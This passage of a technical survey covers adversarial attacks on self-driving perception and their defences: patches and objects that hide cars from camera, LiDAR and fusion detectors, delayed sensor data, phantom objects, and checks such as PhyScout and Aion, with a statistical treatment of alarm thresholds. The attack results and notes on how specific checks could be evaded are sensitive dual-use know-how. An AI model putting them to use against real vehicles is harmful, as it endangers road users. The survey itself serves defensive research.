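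Attacks are also likely to be much rarer than ordinary errors. Suppose the camera misses 1% of nearby cars for ordinary reasons, and one car in 100,000 carries a working patch. Out of 100,000 cars, the check then finds about 1,000 ordinary misses and one attack. The cause of a miss may not matter for braking, because there is a vehicle ahead in either case. It matters more for whether the system should keep relying on the camera for the rest of the journey.

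When sensors disagree, a fusion network can rely on the wrong one. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* reports attacks on either the images or the radar points going into five fusion algorithms. Camera attacks, mostly forms of blur, badly damaged the results even though the radar data was intact. Radar attacks did much less harm. The paper attributes the difference to how heavily these algorithms depend on detailed camera features, and recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately. Although blur isn't a patch, the result shows that an unattacked second sensor doesn't protect a system that relies mostly on the attacked one.

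### Adding a third sensor

With a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, the system can take a vote on whether an object is there. Suppose each sensor gives the wrong answer in 1% of encounters, independently of the others. Two sensors then disagree in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of encounters, and both are wrong in 0.01%. A majority of three is wrong in

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

A majority vote of three sensors is wrong three times as often as a single pair of sensors is jointly wrong, because any of the three pairs can be wrong together. But the vote gives an answer in the 2% of encounters that two sensors leave unresolved.

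Majority voting works best when sensors fail independently, which is again a doubtful assumption. Fog impairs both cameras and LiDAR, so both could miss a car and outvote a radar that detected it. An attacker who fools two sensors also wins the vote, and *Agent-OBJ* (2026) presents a single three-dimensional object that degrades both camera-only and camera-LiDAR detectors. A system that follows the majority should therefore still record the disagreement. Each sensor's vote is also more useful on some questions than on others. Radar can help establish that an object exists and how fast it is moving, but it is of little use for telling whether a stationary object is a person or a post.

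Some camera outputs cannot be checked against another sensor. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, say that only a camera can read traffic signs, identify lane markings and recognise the colour of a traffic light. This is slightly too strong for lane markings, because paint often reflects LiDAR's laser light more strongly than tarmac does. But neither LiDAR nor radar can confirm the wording of a sign. A stored map could supply the expected speed limit, though not for temporary signs or recent changes.

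### PhyScout and the fixed points in an image

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a single camera to check the car's reported position and its list of obstacles, whichever sensors produced them. Like the robot check that Xu, Deng and Zhang published in 2025, it measures how far distinctive points in the image are from where the car's reported state implies they should be. A conventional algorithm finds these points, so a pattern that fools a neural network doesn't necessarily affect them.

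PhyScout applies a different test to each kind of falsehood:

| What is false | Evidence from the image | Condition for an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sudden jump in the car's position | Points across the scene | The position jumps but the points move smoothly |
| A gradual drift in the car's position | Points across the scene, shifted by the reported motion | Error above 40 |
| An obstacle that isn't there | Points inside its box, placed at the reported distance | Error above 10 |
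| A missing obstacle | Points inside a box predicted from the previous frame | The box disappears but the error stays below 10 |
| A wrong label | Points inside the object's box | The label changes but the error stays below 10 |

The last two tests are the most relevant to patches. Both depend on an earlier correct detection, so PhyScout can flag a car that disappears from the detections but not one that was never detected. A LiDAR comparison covers that case. The tests also have no obvious way to distinguish an attack from an ordinary detector error, because a box that drops out for one frame without an attack meets the same condition.

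Most of the evaluation used false messages instead of patches. Xu and colleagues ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, in the Carla simulator and altered its internal data, for example by changing a car's label to "bird". PhyScout identified each kind of false data in 55 to 75 milliseconds, while the data took 208 milliseconds to reach the simulated car's controls. PhyScout ran without a graphics processor and used about 8% of the main processor's capacity while the car was driving. They chose the alarm thresholds by testing each attack in five scenes, with five attacked and five normal runs.

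The only patch trial with a real vehicle took place indoors. A small ground vehicle started 5 metres from printed stop signs, set at three different angles, and drove towards them at 1 metre a second. PhyScout detected every altered sign and raised no alarms for the unaltered ones. As with VisionGuard's road test, such a short approach to one sign is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary driving.

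Xu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could disturb the points. In a scene from KITTI, they had to move more than 62% of the points in the image to affect the calculated error. The average error stayed below 5 even with patches up to 96 pixels wide that were optimised to increase it. These results suggest that the check on the car's position is hard to disturb, because it depends on points all over the scene. The test for hidden objects may be easier to disturb, because it uses only the points inside one box, and a patch on the back of a car could cover most of them. The attacker would want to increase the error there, because PhyScout reports a missing obstacle only when the error stays low.

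### When the timestamps are false

All these comparisons rely on knowing when each measurement was made. Shahriar and colleagues exploited this with an attack they named DejaVu, in which an attacker who has broken into the car's internal network makes old sensor data appear current. The images and scans are genuine, so a search for patches or false laser points finds nothing.

The researchers delayed the data going into three fusion models. MVXNet, a camera-LiDAR detector, scored 84.1 out of 100 for cars on KITTI with no delay. Delaying the LiDAR by a single frame cut this to 9.7, while delaying the camera had almost no effect. The score of BEVFusion, a newer detector, fell from 88.8 to 30.5 on the nuScenes dataset with a one-frame LiDAR delay, and to 9.6 when both sensors were a frame late. The third model, which does tracking, depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay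 reduced its accuracy by 73%.

Part of the fall on KITTI is probably due to the scoring rule. The usual KITTI test counts a car as found only if the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true one. For a car 4 metres long, a box shifted lengthwise by just over 0.7 metres fails. A relative speed of about 25 km/h produces that shift in the tenth of a second between scans. The detector may therefore still report many of the "missed" cars, slightly out of place.

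Stale data can still cause serious errors. In a simulation with Autoware, another open-source driving system, outdated LiDAR scans led the car into a head-on collision with a truck. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues have not tested the attack on a real vehicle, and an attacker would need network access and detailed knowledge of the car's systems.

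When a LiDAR scan is late, a cross-modal check finds a mismatch for every object with a high relative speed, and the single mismatch caused by a patch could be lost among them. Worse, if the scan was made before a car pulled out and a patch makes the camera miss that car, the check would find no mismatch because the car would be missing from both.

### Checking the alignment itself

Aion is a detector for this problem, which Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, designed to work without trusting the timestamps. They argue that PhyScout catches gross falsehoods but would miss small timing errors within the software's tolerance. Aion works in four steps:

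1. A neural network converts each image and each LiDAR scan into a list of 256 numbers. Its training rewards similar lists for data from the same moment and penalises similar lists for data from different moments. The penalty is smaller for neighbouring frames, which really do look alike.
2. Aion compares three recent images with three recent scans, giving a three-by-three grid of similarities. Each value is close to 1 if the network judges that the image and scan belong together.
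3. An algorithm called dynamic time warping finds the path through the grid with the highest total similarity. When the sensors are in step, the path follows the diagonal and the total is close to 3.
4. If one sensor lags, the best path leaves the diagonal or its total falls, and the anomaly score rises.

The researchers tested Aion by rearranging frames in KITTI and nuScenes recordings. The table gives the AUC for three of the seven timing errors on KITTI.

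| Timing error | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen on one frame | 97.2% | 96.9% | 12.7% |
| Gradual drift | 94.3% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Frames in reverse order | 94.0% | 94.3% | 52.2% |

An AUC of 12.7% means that Aion rated attacked data as less suspicious than clean data about 87% of the time. The result on nuScenes was similar, at 9.8%. When both sensors freeze at the same moment, every image matches every scan, so the grid looks even more consistent than in normal driving. A parked car in an empty street produces the same pattern without any attack.

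Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding a third source, such as the car's motion sensors. If the wheels are turning while the camera and LiDAR both show a motionless scene, something is wrong. Aion adds only 3.3 milliseconds of processing, so there is time for another comparison.

### Several cameras with overlapping views

Cars without LiDAR often have several cameras whose views overlap. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a neural network that detects attacks using images from three such cameras, taken at two moments 50 milliseconds apart. One part compares the three views, and another compares the two moments. The network classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or digital noise that makes an object detector report objects that aren't there.

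In the Carla simulator, the detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each. The test drive followed a different route from the training drive but included the same three types of attack. The tests did not include physical patches or an attacker who knew about the detector.

The perfect score also may not be due to the comparison between cameras. A simple measure of image sharpness, which doesn't compare cameras, found all the blurred samples and mistook 0.8% of the others for blurred. A network trained on examples of stripes might likewise recognise them in a single image.

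Cameras with overlapping views provide only weakly independent checks against a patch. Two cameras a metre apart view a car 20 metres ahead from directions that differ by about 3 degrees, and attackers design patches to work over a much wider range of angles, so a patch that fools one camera would usually fool the other. Overlapping cameras are more useful against interference with one camera's hardware, which may not affect the other camera. Together they can also estimate distance, which could help distinguish a flat picture of a person from a real person.

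### Two models reading the same image

Chen and colleagues compare two neural networks that read the same camera image. One is an ordinary object detector. The other does instance segmentation, which means that it outlines the exact pixels belonging to each object. A detection is consistent if both models report an object with the same label and their boxes have an IoU above a set level, such as 0.5. If the detector reports N₁ objects, the segmentation model reports N₂ and M of these match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N₁ and M/N₂:

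C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

With ten objects from one model, eight from the other and seven matches, C is 14/18, or 0.78. A low score raises the alarm.

The main tests used faint noise spread over the whole image. Chen and colleagues attacked six detectors and five segmentation models on 1,000 driving images and tried all 30 pairings of a detector with a segmentation model as a check. The AUC was above 85% for every pair, above 95% for most and 99.9% for the best.

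The best pairs of models shared the same type of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, even though noise designed for one model also damages others with a similar backbone. An attack on a detector with the common ResNet-50 backbone cut the detector's score from 30.2 to 0.18. It also cut the score of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, while the score of a segmentation model with a different backbone fell only from 21.0 to 9.4. But the two similar models failed in different ways, reporting different numbers of false objects with different labels and sizes. They also agreed more closely on clean images, so the attack stood out.

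That advice about backbones may not apply to patches. A patch that hides one car doesn't fill the image with false objects, and if it hides the car from both models, their outputs match. For this kind of attack, a model that the patch doesn't fool is more useful than one that fails in a different way.

The score also averages over the whole image, which dilutes the effect of a patch. If both models correctly report ten objects and a patch then hides one of them from the detector, C falls from 1 to 18/19, or 0.95. Chen and colleagues report an average of 0.91 on clean images for one pair of models, so an image with a hidden car could score higher than the average clean image. If only one object is in view, hiding it reduces C to zero. Scoring each unmatched object separately, as in the LiDAR comparison, would avoid the dilution.

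Noise designed to fool both models and make their outputs agree raised C to 0.52, from 0.1 under an attack on the detector alone, while both models still performed very badly. The AUC remained at 95% even when the attack gave agreement nearly all the weight.

The one physical test, described in an appendix, used a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern. A test car approached it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres the object detector failed to recognise the sign, but the segmentation model still found it, and the check logged an attack. The pattern targeted only the detector, so the test does not show how well the check would work against a printed pattern designed to fool both models.

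## Attacks that fool several sensors or the fusion step

An attacker can defeat a system with several sensors either by fooling one sensor so that its error passes through the fusion model, or by causing the sensors to make the same error.

Papers often call either one an attack on sensor fusion, but only the first leaves a disagreement that a check on the separate sensors might still find.

### How a fusion model combines its inputs

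Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, sort fusion designs by the stage at which the sensors' data meet:

- Decision-level fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and combines their lists of objects.
- Data-level fusion uses information from one sensor to enrich the input from another, for example by attaching image features to LiDAR points.
- Feature-level fusion converts each sensor's data into numbers called features, then merges the features before it detects anything.

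Only decision-level fusion produces two separate lists of detections that a check can match. When Cheng and colleagues wrote their paper, the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware used decision-level fusion, but the most accurate research models mostly used feature-level fusion.

In a simple version of feature-level fusion, each merged feature c is a weighted sum of a camera feature a and a LiDAR feature b. Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and both features are 5 when a car is present:

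c = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5

If a patch pushes the camera feature down to −10, c becomes −4 + 3 = −1. But c is also −1 when both features are −1, as they might be on an empty road, so the later layers can't detect the disagreement between the sensors from c alone. A real model has thousands of features and could in principle learn to recognise such a conflict. However, cameras and LiDAR seldom disagree this much in ordinary training data, so training does little to develop that ability.

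A separate LiDAR detector never receives the camera image, so its output stays the same whatever the patch does to the image. An explicit check against its output might therefore still detect an attack that succeeds against the fused model.

### Fooling the fused model through the camera

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), Park, Liu and colleagues gave an early demonstration of such an attack on AVOD, a camera-LiDAR detector, using the KITTI driving dataset. They had full access to the model but altered only the images, and they ran all the tests digitally. Small changes spread across the image hid 94% of vehicles and 97% of pedestrians and cyclists. A single patch, resized and added to many different vehicles, hid 64% of them, while patches of random noise hid none.

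They also made the model report false vehicles, with 89% success. They discarded any candidate box that contained no LiDAR points, so each false vehicle was in a place where the laser had hit something. A check only for the presence of LiDAR points would therefore have accepted these false vehicles, but a check that required a LiDAR detector to find a vehicle there might have rejected them.

AVOD's vulnerability to altered images is surprising because the model depends mainly on LiDAR. Park and colleagues paired every image with every LiDAR scan from 600 samples, giving 360,000 combinations, nearly all mismatched. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes correctly according to the LiDAR. Images optimised to mislead the model did affect its detections, even though unrelated street scenes hardly did. How much a model normally relies on a sensor is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attacker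 can do through it.

Training AVOD on attacked images lowered the attack's success rate at hiding vehicles from 94% to 63%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images. Park and colleagues suggested checking the sensors against one another before the final detection model, but did not test this.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on six newer camera-LiDAR detectors, using the nuScenes dataset. They again had full knowledge of each model and left the LiDAR data untouched. One attack placed a patch 1 metre square on the vehicle ahead, covering about a ninth of its rear. The vehicle's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 needed to count as a detection. Detection of other objects in the scene did not change.

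The table lists the attack results alongside each model's mean average precision on clean data, both when its developers trained it with LiDAR alone and when they trained it with both sensors. Cheng and colleagues give these precision figures for five of the six models.

| Model | Quality, LiDAR alone | Quality, both sensors | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
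| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 0.168 |

For DeepInteraction, adding the camera improved clean quality by only 0.007, yet the patch cut the target's score by 83% through that camera. The LiDAR-only versions were nearly as good as the fused ones, so a separate LiDAR detector would probably have found most of the vehicles the patch hid. Cheng and colleagues did not run one alongside the attack, but they mentioned that disagreement between the two sensors' outputs could reveal an attack.

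Their other attack used a patch of 2 by 2.5 metres on the road, 7 metres ahead of a stationary car. Average detection quality fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 for BEVFusion-MIT, while the other four models were practically unaffected. The paper's abstract gives only the larger fall, which comes from one model in one scene at a traffic light. A larger road patch, 3 by 5 metres, lost almost all its effect at 10 metres.

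The difference between the models seems to come from the part of the network that processes the image. The two vulnerable models used a transformer, which combines information from across the whole image, while most of the others used a convolutional network, which concentrates on small areas. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. This change would help against a patch on the road but not against one on the target.

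The physical test used a printed copy of the road patch and phone photographs of three people standing behind it. The photographs were swapped into 30 frames of the dataset, which kept their original LiDAR scans of pedestrians in similar positions. The average score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The printed patch therefore worked when photographed with a real camera, even though the LiDAR data contained people in the right places. But the test did not record the patch with a camera and LiDAR together, and no vehicle drove towards it.

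### Cameras and radar

Camera attacks also did far more damage than radar attacks in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, an October 2026 study of two object detectors and three depth-estimation models. The researchers disturbed one sensor at a time in nuScenes data, using three radar attacks and eight camera attacks. Seven of the camera attacks were kinds of blur and the eighth simulated a lens held in front of the camera, so none was a printed patch.

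The table compares strong vertical motion blur in the camera images with radar distances that were wrong by 200%, the most damaging radar attack for nearly every model.

| Model | Task | Change under camera blur | Change under radar error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RADIANT | Object detection | Quality down 25% | Quality down 4% |
| CRN | Object detection | Quality down 25% | Quality down 8% |
| RC-PDA | Depth | Error up 175% | Error up 21% |
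| Cam&mmWave | Depth | Error up 412% | Error up 13% |
| DORN | Depth | Error up 333% | Error up 17% |

Blur and wrong distances have no common scale, so the table doesn't measure exactly how much more the camera matters. Even the mildest vertical blur raised depth errors by 251% for Cam&mmWave, 104% for DORN and 48% for RC-PDA, but the paper's summary presents the 251% figure as a general result.

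The figures for object detection may understate the loss in front of the car, because the researchers blurred only the front camera of the six on nuScenes vehicles. Under most kinds of strong blur, RADIANT's quality settled at about 0.27 and CRN's at about 0.35. One would expect these scores if the front camera had become almost useless and the other five supplied the remaining detections.

According to the paper, these detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. This protects them from false radar points, but if a patch prevents the camera from proposing the car ahead, the detector may discard the car's radar echo because it matches no proposal. A cross-modal check needs that unmatched echo as evidence, so it has to read the radar data before the fusion model filters it.

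The researchers outline such a check but do not test it. For a point that both sensors can measure, they divide the difference between the two distances by the sum of their uncertainties:

disagreement = |camera distance − radar distance| / (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty)

If the camera system puts an object at 60 metres, give or take 6, and the radar puts it at 20 metres, give or take 1, the score is the 40-metre difference divided by the combined uncertainty of 7 metres, or about 5.7. Dividing by the uncertainties keeps the camera's ordinary long-range errors from constantly raising alarms. However, an attacker can exploit this with a patch that makes the camera system report a large uncertainty, which lowers the score.

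### One object that misleads both sensors

All the attacks described so far leave one sensor's data intact. Other researchers have tried to make an object that misleads both sensors by changing a property that both can measure.

A camera and a LiDAR both respond to an object's shape. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this to design solid objects that driving systems fail to detect and so hit. They reported success rates above 90% across several object types and fusion methods. They 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real cameras and LiDAR, but tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where the car hit the object every time.

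*Agent-OBJ*, from November 2026, pursues the same aim without access to the models' internals. It generates a pedestrian-like figure and adjusts its shape and clothing using only the boxes and scores that the detectors return. The researchers inserted figures digitally into 50 nuScenes frames, 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car, and turned each to four angles, but did not build physical versions. The table shows how often a camera detector and a camera-LiDAR fusion detector missed the figure.

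| What the attack was optimised against | Missed by camera detector | Missed by fusion detector | Missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary generated figure) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Camera detector only | 78% | 23% | 20.3% |
| Fusion detector only | 15% | 87% | 13.7% |
| Both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

A figure designed to fool one detector seldom fooled the other, so using both provides some protection against an attacker who plans for only one. Designing a figure to fool both lowered the attacker's success rate by ten percentage points against the camera detector and not at all against the fusion detector. Figures also kept much of their effect when the researchers replaced a detector without redesigning the figures. After a change of camera detector, 53.7% escaped both detectors, and after a change of fusion detector, 66.2% did.

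These results leave open whether a camera-LiDAR check would detect the attack. Both detectors in the table use the camera image, and the researchers never tested a detector that used LiDAR alone. Cheng and colleagues showed with their patches that a fusion detector can miss an object that is clear in the LiDAR data, so the figures may fool both detectors through the camera image without affecting LiDAR detection.

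The paper also gives results for the older attack by Cao and colleagues: 18.6% against the camera detector, 44.2% against the fusion detector and 20.9% against both. The last figure can't be right if all three come from the same trials, because an object missed by both detectors is also missed by the camera detector. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that the older attack performs badly.

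Attacks on visible and infrared cameras come closer to testing a cross-sensor check, because they try to fool both detectors at once. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, used a separate detector for each image and counted a success only when both missed the person. Their patches rely on shape, which appears in both visible and infrared images. In digital tests on 120 image pairs, the patches hid 73% of people from a pair of YOLOv3 detectors. Patches of the same size and in the same places, but with other shapes, hid only about 5%.

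The researchers then attached patches to a real person and filmed with both kinds of camera, collecting about 200 frames for each condition.

| Condition | Frames in which both detectors missed the person |
| --- | --- |
| Indoors, standing, facing the cameras, 4 metres away | 73.5% |
| Turned by 15 degrees | 67.0% |
| Turned by 30 degrees | 46.5% |
| 6 metres away | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

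This is good evidence that a single object can make two real sensors give the same wrong result. However, the conditions were fairly easy for the attack, since the distances were short and the person barely moved. The detectors also reported a person only at a confidence of 0.7 or higher, and a system with a lower threshold would have found the person more often.

A check would still have had some detections to use. In the best condition for the attacker, at least one detector found the person in 26.5% of frames, or two to three of the ten frames that Wei and colleagues recorded each second. Whenever only one detector found the person, the two detectors' lists disagreed.

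*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, reports success rates above 80% against several detectors. It also extends the method to vehicles and makes the patches less sensitive to camera angle. According to the paper, two earlier attacks on cameras and LiDAR, which placed a specially shaped object on a car's roof, had worked only in simulated scenes.

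*MEC-Patch*, the visible-infrared patch from August 2026, has also worked only in simulation. Its infrared pattern comes from differences in emissivity, which the researchers expect to be more stable than differences in temperature. A surface radiates power in proportion to εT⁴, where ε is its emissivity and T its absolute temperature. If the whole patch warms up, T⁴ rises by the same factor everywhere, so the ratio of the power radiated by two parts of the pattern stays the same. The calculation leaves out the heat that surfaces reflect from their surroundings. The researchers argue that reflection matters little when the object is warmer than its surroundings, but that argument would not apply to a car left outside overnight.

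The reported success rates were 64% to 86% on three datasets with five kinds of detector. They fell to between 53.5% and 59% in a mix of simulated settings that included snow, desert and city streets at night. The patch could cover up to 30% of the target's box, and smaller patches were much less effective.

Evaluating a check requires knowing how often both images mislead the detector at once, which the paper does not clearly report. For YOLOv5, it gives attack success rates of 64.2% in visible light and 76.8% in infrared. If both figures come from the same image pairs, the two attacks succeed together in at least 41% of cases (64.2 + 76.8 − 100) and at most 64.2%. In the remaining cases, the detector is still right on at least one image.

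A stereo pair of cameras has a similar weakness. It computes depth by finding the same detail in both images and measuring how far it has shifted. *DepthVanish* (2025) presents patches that disrupt this matching, even when printed and placed in front of a commercial depth camera. Stereo depth is therefore not a fully independent check on what a camera detects.

### Two devices creating one phantom

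An attacker can also use separate equipment for each sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, April 2026) describes a creation attack that combines an infrared projection aimed at the camera's view with false signals sent into the LiDAR. The aim is to make both sensors report a car or a pedestrian at the same point on an empty road.

Khan and Hasan simulated the equipment's effects instead of building it. They added a picture of the object to each image and a matching cluster of points to each LiDAR scan, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. In 400 scenes from KITTI, the perception model detected 85.5% of the false objects. It detected 176 of 200 cars, with an average confidence score of 0.75, and 166 of 200 pedestrians, with an average of 0.56.

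The 85.5% figure is a poor measure of how difficult the attack is. The objects came from real KITTI scenes, so the test mostly measured whether a detector recognises realistic data pasted into a new place. A detector that failed this test would probably miss real pedestrians too.

It is also unclear how much the camera half of the attack contributed, because Khan and Hasan did not test the false points without the picture or the picture without the false points. They describe their detection network as a fusion model, but it is a version of PointPillars, which was designed for LiDAR points. If the false LiDAR points alone would have produced most of the detections, the experiment shows a LiDAR attack with a matching image added. The image would still matter against a system with an explicit check, because it would give the camera's detector an object to detect.

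Even when two sensors agree on such a phantom, their data may contain signs that it is fake. A solid pedestrian blocks laser pulses that would otherwise reach the road behind, leaving a gap in the scan. Khan and Hasan added their points to the original scan without removing any, so the points behind each phantom remained. Checking for a gap might have exposed many of these phantoms, although a real attack device could also overwrite some of the returns behind them. A phantom that appears suddenly also lacks the earlier positions that 3D-TC2 and ADoPT look for in LiDAR scans.

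### Does attacking two sensors cost more?

Defenders can answer that fooling two sensors is much harder than fooling one. For an attacker with two devices, this is convincing. According to Khan and Hasan, such an attacker would need to:

- be near the car, with a clear line of sight to both sensors;
- estimate how the camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other;
- deliver both false signals within the tens of milliseconds in which the system pairs an image with a scan;
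- keep adjusting the aim as the car moves, in spite of sunlight that weakens the projection.

Needing both devices to work at once also lowers the attack's chance of success. Suppose each device works in 80% of frames, independently of the other, and a tracker needs six consecutive detections to confirm an object. One device alone would succeed six times in a row with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Both devices work together in only 64% of frames, so the probability falls to 0.64⁶, or about 7%. An attacker who stays close to the car can keep trying, but whenever only one device works, the sensors disagree and the check can detect it. Man and colleagues made a similar argument about attacks that falsify several of PercepGuard's inputs at once.

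Adding a LiDAR raises the cost of the car far more than the cost of the attack if the fusion model has no separate check, because the attacker doesn't have to touch the LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues chose to attack the camera because earlier attacks on camera-LiDAR systems had needed laser equipment or industrial 3D printers, while a patch needs only an ordinary print.

Comparing sensors also gives less protection when one physical object misleads both. In Wei and colleagues' attack, both cameras see the same patch in the same place, so the two halves of the attack need no synchronisation. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the cameras are mounted. Most of the extra work is in designing the patch, which has to balance its effects on the two sensors. When Wei and colleagues just added together the progress against each detector, success fell from 73% to 51%, because some patches did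 well in one image and badly in the other. But a computer does this work before the attack, and it doesn't have to be repeated each time someone uses the patch.

How well one object can fool two sensors depends on what both sensors measure. Visible and infrared cameras both record the surface facing them, and a flat patch can change how that surface looks to both, but it hardly alters the object's shape. To fool a LiDAR as well as a camera, Cao and colleagues and the *Agent-OBJ* researchers designed whole solid objects, which is a different task from hiding an existing car. The roof-mounted objects in the simulated attacks were meant to hide existing cars, but Wei and colleagues considered them difficult to make and impractical to fit.

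None of the attacks described here tried to mislead a camera and a radar with the same object. For now, the argument that several sensors are harder to fool than one is most persuasive when a LiDAR or radar independently detects a large vehicle and the system compares that detection with the camera's before merging them.

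## Setting thresholds, waiting times and the response to an alarm

A LiDAR that independently detects the car ahead is useful only if the vehicle responds sensibly when the camera's output conflicts with the LiDAR's. Published error rates are a poor guide to choosing that response because they are measured per frame or per track, while passengers notice how many alarms occur per hour.

### From error rates to alarms per hour

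PercepGuard's false alarm rate of 5% applies to each tracked object. If ten new tracks appear every minute, the check examines 600 an hour:

600 × 0.05 = 30 false alarms an hour

At the 23.3% that Yu and colleagues measured when they retested PercepGuard, the figure would be 140.

The true number could be higher still. The 5% that Man and colleagues report appears to count one prediction per track, but PercepGuard repeats its comparison every time a new box arrives. An object that stays in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second is checked nearly 300 times, and a single wrong prediction raises an alarm.

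An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, so ADAV's inferred false-alarm rate of 19% per frame would mean about 20,500 falsely flagged frames. To raise only one false alarm an hour, a check that judges every frame separately needs a rate of 1 in 108,000, compared with 1 in 600 for a check that judges each track once.

Rates that low are hard to measure. If a check raises no alarms in T hours of ordinary driving, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/T per hour. Mu tested ADAV on 100 clean clips of 40 seconds each, or 67 minutes in all. Yu and colleagues recorded 8.6 hours on the road with PhySense, and even if it had raised no false alarms in that time, the test would only rule out rates above about one every 2.9 hours.

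### Why almost all alarms are false

Let π be the share of objects under attack, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm comes from a real attack:

P(attack | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose again that one car in 100,000 carries a working patch. With d = 99% and f = 5%, the probability that an alarm is real is about 0.0002, or roughly one in 5,000. At 600 tracks an hour, the car would meet a patch about once every 167 hours of driving and raise about 5,000 false alarms in that time.

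The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before it × d/f

Here d/f is 0.99/0.05, or about 20, so an alarm makes an attack about 20 times as likely as before. Attacks are so rare that one is still unlikely even after an alarm. Reducing false alarms would help more than raising the detection rate, because halving the false alarm rate doubles d/f, while raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% hardly changes it.

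Some published figures look better than they would on the road because attacks are much more common in the tests. ADAV's precision of 0.83 on large patches comes from a test in which half of the videos had a patch. If one frame in 100,000 contained a patch and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 1 in 20,000. Mu also tuned the alarm threshold by giving clean and attacked video equal weight, which makes sense only if attacks are common or a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

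Those costs belong in the threshold. Let F be the cost of responding when there is no attack, and M the harm that the response prevents when there is one. Responding is worthwhile if

strength of the evidence > ((1 − π)/π) × (F/M)

For a simple alarm, the strength of the evidence is d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With one attack per 100,000 objects, a PercepGuard alarm justifies a response only if the response causes less than about 1/5,000 of the harm it would prevent in a real attack. Recording the event and leaving slightly more room behind the car in front both cause almost no harm. Emergency braking on a motorway far exceeds the limit because it can itself cause a crash.

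One threshold therefore can't suit every response. Man and colleagues tested a version of PercepGuard that raises an alarm when the network's confidence in the detector's label falls below an adjustable level, which would make several thresholds possible. For example, if the detector reports a person, a system could record the event when the network's confidence in "person" falls below 30% and act only when it falls below 1%.

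In this calculation, a false alarm is any alarm raised when there was no attacker. Some false alarms are still useful, as when a LiDAR finds a car that the camera has missed in the dark. PercepGuard's false alarms are mostly less useful, because they tend to occur when the detector is right and the check is wrong.

### Voting over several frames

A system can cut false alarms by waiting for more than one flagged frame. A voting rule raises the alarm when at least m of the last n frames are flagged. If each frame is flagged with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n frames satisfy the rule is

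Σ from j = m to n of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of n.

Take ADAV's figures for large patches, with 95% of attacked frames and 19% of clean frames flagged. Suppose the system requires five flagged frames in a row. The chance of catching an attack in its first five frames is 0.95⁵, or 77%. On clean video, a new run of five needs one unflagged frame followed by five flagged ones:

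108,000 × 0.81 × 0.19⁵ ≈ 22 false alarms an hour

The next table compares this rule with some others. It counts one false alarm each time a rule becomes satisfied.

| Frames that must be flagged | False alarms an hour | Attacks caught within ten frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one frame | 16,600 | nearly 100% |
| 4 of the last 5 | 370 | over 99.9% |
| 5 in a row | 22 | 97% |
| 8 of the last 10 | 3.5 | 99% |
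| 9 of the last 10 | 0.2 | 91% |

Requiring detections in eight of ten frames is better on both measures than requiring five detections in a row, provided the car can wait a third of a second. Requiring consecutive detections is wasteful because a single missed frame restarts the count.

Man and colleagues also found, in real data, that the share of frames flagged was a better basis for one decision per track than the longest unbroken run of flagged frames, with run lengths of two to six. This held for both of the earlier detectors they compared with PercepGuard, which judge one frame at a time. NIC looks for unusual activity inside the neural network, and SCEME looks for objects that don't fit the rest of the scene.

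Voting across frames suits checks that keep raising alarms throughout an attack. A check that compares only neighbouring frames flags a steady wrong label once, when the label first appears, so a five-frame rule would discard that alarm. Such a check needs a longer history, or the system has to accept single-frame alarms from it.

### Cumulative tests

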